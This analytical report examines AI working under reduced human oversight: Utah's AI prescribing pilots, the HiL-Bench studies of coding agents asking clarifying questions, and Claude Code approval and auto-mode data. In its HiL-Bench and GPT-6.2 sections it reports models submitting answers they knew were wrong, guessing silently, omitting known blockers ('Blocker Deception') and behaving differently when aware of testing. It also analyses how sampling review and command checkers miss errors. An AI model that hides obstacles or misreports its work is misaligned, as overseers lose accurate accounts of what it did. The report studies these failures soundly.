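To save much more time, a programme would have to let the AI clear some women by itself, as CoDoC does. In MASAI's first 40,000 women, radiologists spent about 600 hours, at 50 readings an hour, on mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. In this group, they found six cancers and recalled 253 women who turned out not to have cancer. Without those readings, the total workload would have been about 80% lower than with double reading.

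AI has already screened patients for another disease without a specialist checking its results. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, detecting 87.2% of cases and correctly clearing 90.7% of the people without the disease. For mammograms, Lång and colleagues prefer to leave every recall decision to a radiologist, partly because the law on using AI as the sole reader is unsettled.

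A programme could remove the last reader in stages, as Utah is doing with doctors' review of AI prescriptions, and have radiologists check a random sample. But cancers are so rare among mammograms with low scores that a sample would reveal little. If radiologists checked 5% of those 30,464 mammograms, they would read about 1,500 and expect to find 0.3 cancers.

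## AI prescribing in Utah with doctors' review reduced in stages

Utah lets a few companies use AI to prescribe medicines. Doctors approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a state office can waive such a rule for one company for up to 12 months if the regulator of that profession also signs the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence.

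Doctronic, a New York start-up, began renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Patients can get another 30, 60 or 90 days of about 190 drugs, such as those for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Nolla Health began a more ambitious pilot on October 5, 2026. Its AI assesses acne from photographs and patients' answers to questions, then chooses a new treatment. The price is $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

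### The stages of review

| | Doctronic, as first agreed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

Accounts of the Nolla pilot differ slightly. The table follows Bruce, but in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. The state's FAQ describes two independent doctors approving each prescription at first, and monthly audits of at least 10% at the end.

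The AI can move to the second stage only after it has treated enough patients, the doctors have agreed with it at least 95% of the time, and it has not missed a single *hard stop*, a condition that forbids it to prescribe.

Doctronic's first stage originally covered 250 patients, whatever drugs they were taking, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The new rule is much better, but drugs in the same group can still carry very different risks. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, lists aspirin in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the groups follow these classes, 250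 renewals without problems might include very few for the riskier drugs.

Few results are public so far. After about three months, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents. When doctors and the AI disagreed, the highest risk rating was "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

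### Cases that go to a doctor

Doctronic's system verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the old prescription label or pill bottle. It then searches Surescripts, a prescription network, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the system asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It must refer a case to a doctor if the case falls outside medical guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also bring in a doctor. The system is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

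Nolla's AI must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, who have severe acne, or whose health makes a drug unsafe. It can choose only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, so anyone who needs tablets goes to a doctor. According to Fadul, patients who don't improve also go to a doctor.

An ordinary program can enforce an age limit without any judgement by the AI. A complicated case is harder to catch because the AI has to recognise it, as a Waymo car has to recognise a problem before it asks for help. Even the simple limits depend on what patients know, and someone who hasn't yet found out they are pregnant will say they aren't.

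The FAQ states that companies gain nothing by passing fewer cases to doctors. That seems doubtful, because a subscription at $4.99 a month pays for very little of a doctor's time.

### Who is liable

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor who works for the company. Patients keep their right to sue, and each company must have malpractice insurance or insure itself. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's output. Under the law that created the programme, the state accepts no liability, as FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements* sets out.

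According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for doctors haven't changed. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of renewals that the AI authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The patient could still sue that doctor, but nobody knows how a court would divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, explains in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't settled such questions, mostly because nobody has brought them a case.

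### What a record without errors proves

Suppose doctors review 100 prescriptions and find no errors. An AI that makes a mistake in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of achieving this (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37), so the clean record is weak evidence against a 1% error rate. With an error rate of 3%, the chance falls just below 5%. A hundred clean cases therefore rule out error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The general rule is

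highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases

After 500 clean cases, the error rate could still be 0.6%. After 1,250, the number of patients in Doctronic's first two stages as originally agreed, it could be 0.24%. These limits may be good enough for minor mistakes, but not for serious harm:

| Serious harm occurs in | None in 100 cases | None in 500 | None in 1,250 | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
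|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 29% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 88% | 30,000 |

An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 10,000 would probably get through either pilot's full review with no serious harm recorded, and would then harm about ten in every 100,000 patients. Skin treatments rarely cause serious harm, which is a good reason to start with them, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding.

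The requirement of no missed hard stops is also weaker than it seems, because only patients who have a hard stop can test it. If, hypothetically, five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI caught all five, it could still miss up to 45% of pregnant patients. The same problem applies to any rare condition. Reviewing more patients without hard stops doesn't solve it, but the companies could test the AI on many made-up cases that contain hard stops.

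Agreement of 95% allows five disagreements in 100 cases. If there are five, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. The percentage also doesn't show whether the doctor or the AI was right, or how serious the mistake was.

The companies had evidence before the pilots began. In a study of 500 urgent-care visits, whose authors included Doctronic's chief executive, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The four mismatches are compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 1.8%, but the study didn't cover renewals. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases, but he didn't say how many errors doctors found. If they found none, the true error rate for similar patients could still be as high as 0.03%.

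### Errors that never enter the count

So far the calculation has assumed that the reviewing doctor notices every mistake. If doctors notice only some, the rule becomes

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (clean cases × share of errors that doctors notice)

If doctors notice only half of the AI's mistakes, its error rate could still be as high as 6%, instead of 3%, after 100 cases in which they found none. Each mistake they miss counts as an agreement and improves the AI's record. Doctors may well miss mistakes, since even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms.

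A second doctor helps. If each doctor independently notices half the errors, together they notice three quarters, and the limit falls to 4%. But both doctors probably read the same answers and photographs, so if a patient forgot to mention a medicine, both may approve the prescription.

The office could add prescriptions with known errors to the doctors' queue and measure how many of the errors they miss. It could also ask the doctors to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which would make their agreement better evidence that the AI was right.

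Some harm appears only weeks later. Doctronic must report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient ends up in hospital and nobody connects it to the renewal, the company has nothing to report. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, which should uncover more problems.

### What sampling can detect

In the last stage, doctors check a share of prescriptions that patients may already be using. The chance that their sample contains at least one error is

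1 − (1 − share sampled)^number of errors

Suppose the AI issues 2,000 prescriptions in a month:

| Errors among the 2,000 | Chance that a 5% sample contains one | Chance that a 10% sample does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% |

With a 5% sample, the AI has to make 59 errors before there is a 95% chance that a doctor reviews at least one of them. With a 10% sample, it has to make 29. Company size doesn't change these numbers. A bigger company reaches 59 errors sooner, but just as many patients have received a wrong prescription by then.

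Sampling works well for detecting a change that affects many patients, such as a software update that makes the AI misread 5% of doses, but badly for one that affects only a small group. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 patients have kidney disease and the update makes the AI wrong about four of them. A 5% sample would take 100 reviews and have a 19% chance of including at least one of the four. Reviewing all 20 patients with kidney disease would take a fifth of the work and include all four errors, but only if somebody has already identified kidney disease as a risk.

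The clean record from the earlier stages gives little protection against such changes, because it covers only the AI and patients of that time. Doctronic plans regular updates and intends to use clinical outcomes in training, so doctors may eventually sample the work of a different model from the one they reviewed in full. The patients may change too, since Fadul hopes to offer Nolla's service to people as young as 13, and evidence from adults may not apply to them.

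The FAQ requires a return to full review after a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours. It doesn't mention updates, although returning to full review after every major update would be the obvious precaution.

Doctronic has other checks that cover every case. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, and a second AI reviews every conversation. A pharmacist may catch a dangerous combination of drugs, but is less likely to notice that the AI didn't ask about a symptom. The second AI may make the same mistakes as the first.

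Sampling saves a lot of work, but the work still grows with the number of patients. If a review takes three minutes, checking a million renewals takes 50,000 hours and checking 5% of them takes 2,500. A sample of fixed size would cap the hours, but doctors would then be less likely to see any given error as the service grew.

### Objections from medical bodies

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. In their letter, they complained that the board had heard about the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They feared that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary oversight by doctors.

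The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about what would happen after that review ended. For the later stages, the officials cited the safety results required before each new stage, random sampling and their power to cancel the pilot. Doctronic described its aim as "safe, evidence-based expansion of routine care access", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

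In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself prove that the AI is safe to use alone. It noted that doctors had rejected, or asked for more information about, some renewals the AI had approved. John Whyte of the American Medical Association also warned of serious risks to patients if AI works without input from doctors, as techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* reports.

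The best argument for the pilots is that ordinary care has gaps too. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have areas short of primary care doctors, and that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks about side effects at every renewal might therefore be safer than the usual practice, even if it makes some mistakes. But Doctronic's plan compares the AI with the doctors who review its work, not with the usual way of renewing prescriptions. A randomised trial like MASAI would be a much better test.

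In response to some of the criticism, the medical board now has a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the office, and independent evaluators will examine new proposals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Mello considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warns that approval of one use of AI can quickly lead to many more. Even if Doctronic renewed prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets without errors, that would be almost no evidence of how well another company's AI chooses a new treatment.

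## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

Nolla's AI has a written list of conditions under which it must pass a patient to a doctor, but a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for a user, usually has no such list. If its instructions leave something out, it has to notice the gap, decide whether it can find the answer by itself, and ask if it can't. In April 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, released HiL-Bench to measure this skill. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took tasks that leading models could usually solve, removed or contradicted information the tasks depended on, and gave each model a tool for asking a person.

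### How the researchers made the gaps

Half of the 300 tasks involve fixing problems in real software projects. The other half involve answering a question by writing a database query in the language SQL. The researchers call each gap a *blocker*, because nobody can do the task correctly without resolving it. There are 1,131 of them, between three and five per task:

| Type | Number | In a software task | In a database task |
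|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 476 | A program needs a fallback value, but nobody has specified it | Count the "quick" pit stops, with no time limit given |
| Ambiguous request | 408 | Handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean several things | Use data from "the early days of the platform" |
| Contradiction | 247 | One source gives administrators a special privilege and another disagrees | Find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric |

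Every blocker has one exact answer, which the researchers stored where the agent can't look it up. They rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. They also checked that models passed a task at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model passed about 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

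Agents discover most of the gaps only while they work. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the leading models, the database questions without access to the databases. It could still ask questions, but it resolved only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases first. An agent therefore can't complete these tasks by asking all its questions at the start.

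### One task, step by step

Three of the paper's examples of blockers concern schools and could plausibly occur in the same task. An analyst might ask for the average "overall" rating of "overcrowded" schools in northern California, but then name places in southern California.

The agent may notice the contradiction before it opens the database and ask which region the analyst means. The tool returns the stored answer. The agent then finds seven rating columns with similar names, so it asks which one holds the overall rating. Finally, it searches the database and the company's notes for a definition of "overcrowded" and finds none. The tool replies "irrelevant question" if the agent asks for general advice on choosing schools, but gives the exact limit if it asks how many pupils make a school overcrowded. With that limit, the agent can write the query.

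The agent could also guess the limit. The query would run without an error and produce a believable average, so the analyst would have no reason to doubt it.

Llama 3.3, an open language model, plays the person who answers questions. It compares each question with a list of phrasings that the researchers prepared for each blocker, then returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". When Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

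### Precision, recall and the combined score

*Question precision* is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real blocker, and *blocker recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Trinh and colleagues combine them in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In the paper's example, an agent resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions to do it. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%, so

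Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88 = 14.5%

An ordinary average would be 44%, which would make asking about everything a good strategy.

The agent in the school task asked four questions, one of them too vague, and resolved all three blockers. This gives it 75% precision, 100% recall and an Ask-F1 of 86%. If it had asked only the first two questions and guessed the limit, it would have had 100% precision, 67% recall and an Ask-F1 of 80%. The scores are close, although the agent can answer correctly in the first case and almost certainly can't in the second. Ask-F1 gives fixed weights to unhelpful questions and unresolved blockers, whereas the act-or-ask rule compares the burden of a question with the loss from a mistake. Users therefore need the pass rate as well.

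### Results in April 2026

Each model had three attempts at every task and passed if at least one was correct.

| Task and model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
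| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The paper's text gives slightly different top scores, 38% for database tasks and 12% for software. Either way, the models could do most of the work when they had the information, but rarely got all of it when they had to ask.

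The scores are low partly because a model that leaves one blocker unresolved fails the whole task. Claude resolved an average of 61% of blockers in the database tasks. A model with a 61% chance of resolving each blocker independently would resolve all four in a typical task 14% of the time (0.61⁴), and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's actual 39%. GPT-5.4 did much better than the same calculation predicts, so its successful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

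All four models resolved fewer than half of the blockers in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because the models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they can always produce a plausible guess. The models can more easily detect that they lack a company's private definition of a "quick" pit stop.

### How each family of models failed

Trinh and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and checked samples of the results by hand. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing. They asked fewer than two questions per task and proceeded confidently from wrong beliefs. In one database task, GPT-5.4 tried to find places with stable economic conditions by using a column called "economic_resilience", which did not exist according to the company's notes. Between 76% and 89% of the GPT models' reasoning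 failures on database tasks started from a wrong belief, whether or not the models could ask questions.

Gemini noticed more gaps but asked too broadly. It asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, and only about a third of them concerned a blocker. Being able to ask did make it more likely to act. Without the question tool, most of its failures in using the database came from never running the decisive query, whereas with the tool, most came from running a wrong one.

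Claude explored for a long time, using up to five times as much text as other models, and was the only one that wrote that a task was impossible. But it often submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short article on the results, reports that Claude did this in nine of 20 "alignment failures" (45%), the cases in which a model pursued the wrong goal or made something up. All 20 came from runs in which Claude had no way to ask questions. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20. Claude evidently sometimes submitted work it had recognised as wrong, but the sample is too small to show how common this was.

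### Training a model to ask

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They trained it on 120 tasks from one domain, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of an attempt, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found.

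These numbers amount to a price for a question. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If p is the chance that a question will find one, asking pays when

0.55 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

or when p is above about 15%. That suits a company whose staff have plenty of time. If the penalty were 1 instead of 0.1, a question would have to be relevant about 65% of the time to be worth asking.

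Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on 30 unseen database tasks and by 17 points on 30 unseen software tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the model wasn't just asking more questions. It also passed a larger share of the tasks, although it wasn't rewarded for correct solutions.

A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, and training on software helped with databases, though the gains were smaller than from training in the same domain. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise what it can't find out for itself. That is plausible, but the same simulated person answered the questions in both domains, so some of the gains may come from learning how to get answers from it, such as by asking about one precise detail at a time. An experiment in which real people answer the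 questions could separate these two explanations.

### Different instructions for commercial agents

The April tests ran every model in the same simple research software, but customers usually use commercial products that add their own tools and instructions to the model. In May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these products, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

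With their normal settings, Codex passed 7% of tasks and Claude Code 3%. The same models had passed 29% and 27% in the research software, though the studies may not have used exactly the same tasks. Both products have a built-in way to ask the user questions, but the agents rarely used it. Some products' instructions strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code.

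The researchers then added a separate tool for asking and experimented with instructions about when and how to use it. The best results were 53% for Codex and 15% for Claude Code. Different instructions helped each agent:

- Codex responded to commands. An instruction that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, combined with a ban on inferring answers from existing code, raised its score from 7.3% to 53.3%. The same combination took Claude Code only to 12%.
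- Claude Code responded more to the ban. Its normal instructions let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer, and it used this permission often. Removing it improved the score by 22% in relative terms. It made little difference to Codex, which was already asking about as much as it could.

The April paper concluded that poor asking was a flaw in the models themselves. The follow-up suggests that conclusion was too strong, at least for GPT-5.5, because changing the instructions raised that model's score sevenfold. Companies can therefore get much better questions without waiting for a better model, but they have to test the instructions on the agent they use.

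The improvement took more human work. Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. Over three attempts, that is 12.6 more questions per task, or about 27 for each additional task it passed. A real team would keep the answers from the first attempt, so it would have fewer questions to answer. But every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, and most everyday requests probably have fewer. An agent that expects to fail unless it asks may interrupt its user over a clear request. Researchers could detect that mistake with AmbiK, which pairs vague kitchen instructions with clear ones, but not with HiL-Bench, which has no complete tasks on which an agent with the tool should ask nothing.

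### Scores near 80% by December

By December 5, 2026, the results in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public leaderboard, had changed completely:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.33 |

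Scale Labs doesn't label the score, and its commentary still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model. But the score is almost certainly the share of tasks passed in three attempts. In the paper, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had pass rates of 9% and 4%, which match their scores here, while their Ask-F1 was 34% and 28%. Most of the scores also correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as Muse Wonder's 79.67%, which is 239 tasks.

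Some older models score much higher on the current list than in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% to 38.33%, so something about the test must have changed. Comparisons within the current list are safer, and there the best score has still doubled since Opus 4.6. The leaders now pass about as many tasks by asking for missing information as the April models passed when given all the information. But progress wasn't steady. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.33%, lower than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7.

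An 80% score may overstate how useful a model is. Users normally want a delegated task done in one attempt, and passing 80% of tasks in three attempts could mean a success rate per attempt anywhere from 27%, if each solved task succeeded only once, to 80%. Scale has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so newer models may have trained on them or on similar ones, and the leaderboard doesn't report the 100 private tasks separately. Finally, a pass rate doesn't show how many questions the agent asked. A model that asked four precise questions per task would be much easier to work with than one that asked 40, even if both passed 80% of tasks.

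### When a clarification is worth most

A good question can still come too late. In one example from Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Their model of this loss is

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depended on it)

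An answer that would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points at the start can add at most 12 points if 70% of the agent's actions so far depended on it and the agent can't undo them.

To measure the loss, Gulati and colleagues used 84 LHAW tasks with missing information. They disabled the agents' tool for asking questions and sent the missing fact in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally took. These are the shares of tasks that agents passed in three attempts when the missing information was a *goal* (what the user wants produced) or an *input* (the data the agent should use).

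| When the agent got the information | Tool use: goal | Tool use: input | Coding: goal | Coding: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

The tool-use tasks were short, at 6 to 20 actions, and a wrong choice of tools at the start could waste most of the work. Learning the goal after 10% of the work raised success by 38 points, but learning it after 30% raised it by only 10. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could work out some of it by exploring.

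Agents that learned the goal only after 90% of the work passed 71% of the coding tasks in Gulati and colleagues' study, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts their summary that a clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. Agents can rewrite code, whereas some other actions are hard to reverse. The figures are rough, because each is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and some coding tasks were so short that all five messages arrived at the first action. But a user who realises halfway through a coding job that the instructions were incomplete should probably still say so.

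In a separate test, three models each ran 100 sessions of simulated office work and could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions came late for a missing goal but in reasonable time for a missing input. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Claude asked less often and later, so the timing of questions can't fully explain the difference in success rates.

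Agents can't rely on asking questions immediately, because Claude Opus 4.6 found few of HiL-Bench's blockers before it had seen the database. The two results are consistent if agents begin by reading. Reading files and tables reveals gaps and commits the agent to very little, so the best time to ask is after reading and before starting to build. Some gaps will still appear later, when the code first runs.

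### A simulated person who is always right and never busy

The scripted answers make HiL-Bench fair and repeatable, but they remove most of what makes asking a person difficult. The stored answer is always correct. If a real user were right 90% of the time, an agent that asked perfect questions in a task with four blockers would receive four correct answers only 66% of the time. Real users may also not know the answer, or change their minds when they see the result. The Waymo assistant who answered "No" about the school bus shows how much harm a confident wrong answer can do.

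In other ways, the simulated person is less helpful than a colleague would be. It never volunteers information or asks what the agent means. If a question covers two blockers, it resolves only one, so an agent has to ask about each gap separately. HiL-Bench therefore rewards a habit that many users would find annoying, since most people would rather get one message with four questions. Suppose each answer takes two minutes and regaining concentration after each interruption takes another five. Four separate questions then take 28 minutes, while a single message with all four takes 13.

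The simulated person also replies immediately, so an agent never has to decide what to do while it waits. OpenAI says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody replies, it makes a sensible assumption where appropriate, but waits for an answer before a consequential decision. This is a reasonable way to treat a busy user, but it depends on the agent judging correctly which decisions are consequential and on the user finding out what it assumed.

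### Obstacles that agents fail to report

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a test of this kind as "Blocker Deception".

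The system card's highlights, discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describe the omitted obstacles as "known". This failure differs from that of GPT-5.4, which usually hadn't noticed that anything was missing, and is closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which submitted an answer after recognising that it was stuck. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ from its test results. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and argues that unchanged scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

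Suppose an agent has to convert a company's foreign sales into dollars, but the exchange rate file is missing. The agent uses last year's rates and reports that the figures are ready. Someone who reviews the code will find no error, because the formulas are correct. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the user could have supplied it in a minute.

Instructions seem to help here too. OpenAI added some to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, but people who use the models in other software may not benefit. HiL-Bench can't measure this improvement because it scores only the questions and the final solution. An agent that reports its guess fails a task just like one that guesses silently, even though its user can correct the mistake much more easily.

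## One person supervising several coding agents

Unlike the simulated person in HiL-Bench, a developer who uses Claude Code or Codex may be reading one agent's work while two others wait for an answer.

### Why the agent stops and why people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. It counts in *turns*. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a user's message and ends when it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Claude itself sorted 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause, and these reasons came up most often:

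| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
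| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In the largest group of interruptions, nearly a third of the total, the user supplied something Claude lacked or corrected a mistake, and Claude had evidently carried on without asking. This group matters most for supervision because only someone who was watching and knew the project could have caught these errors.

The study also found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became harder. Neither finding shows that Claude asked at the right moments, and on HiL-Bench, models of that period left many information gaps unresolved.

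People let Claude run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

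This probably explains only part of the increase. Suppose people interrupt one fixed share of turns in sessions with automatic approval and another in the rest. To produce both pairs of figures, those shares would have to be 21% and 1% respectively, an implausibly large difference. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks or notice trouble sooner, and Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

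The study covers one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking Claude's classifications against the sessions themselves. New users approved every action partly because that was the default setting. People who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

### Approving commands one at a time

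Under that default, Claude Code asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and used the term *approval fatigue* for the way people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later acceptance rate of 97%.

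If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people refuse the harmful commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. People refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

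An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures also show how often the checker and the testers agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed, the testers refused only six. If every command had needed approval from both the checker and a tester, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. But they would have to be many times more careful for their approval to be a good safeguard. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because users want fewer interruptions.

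In August 2026, Anthropic made the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If the checker blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the checker is better than constant approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

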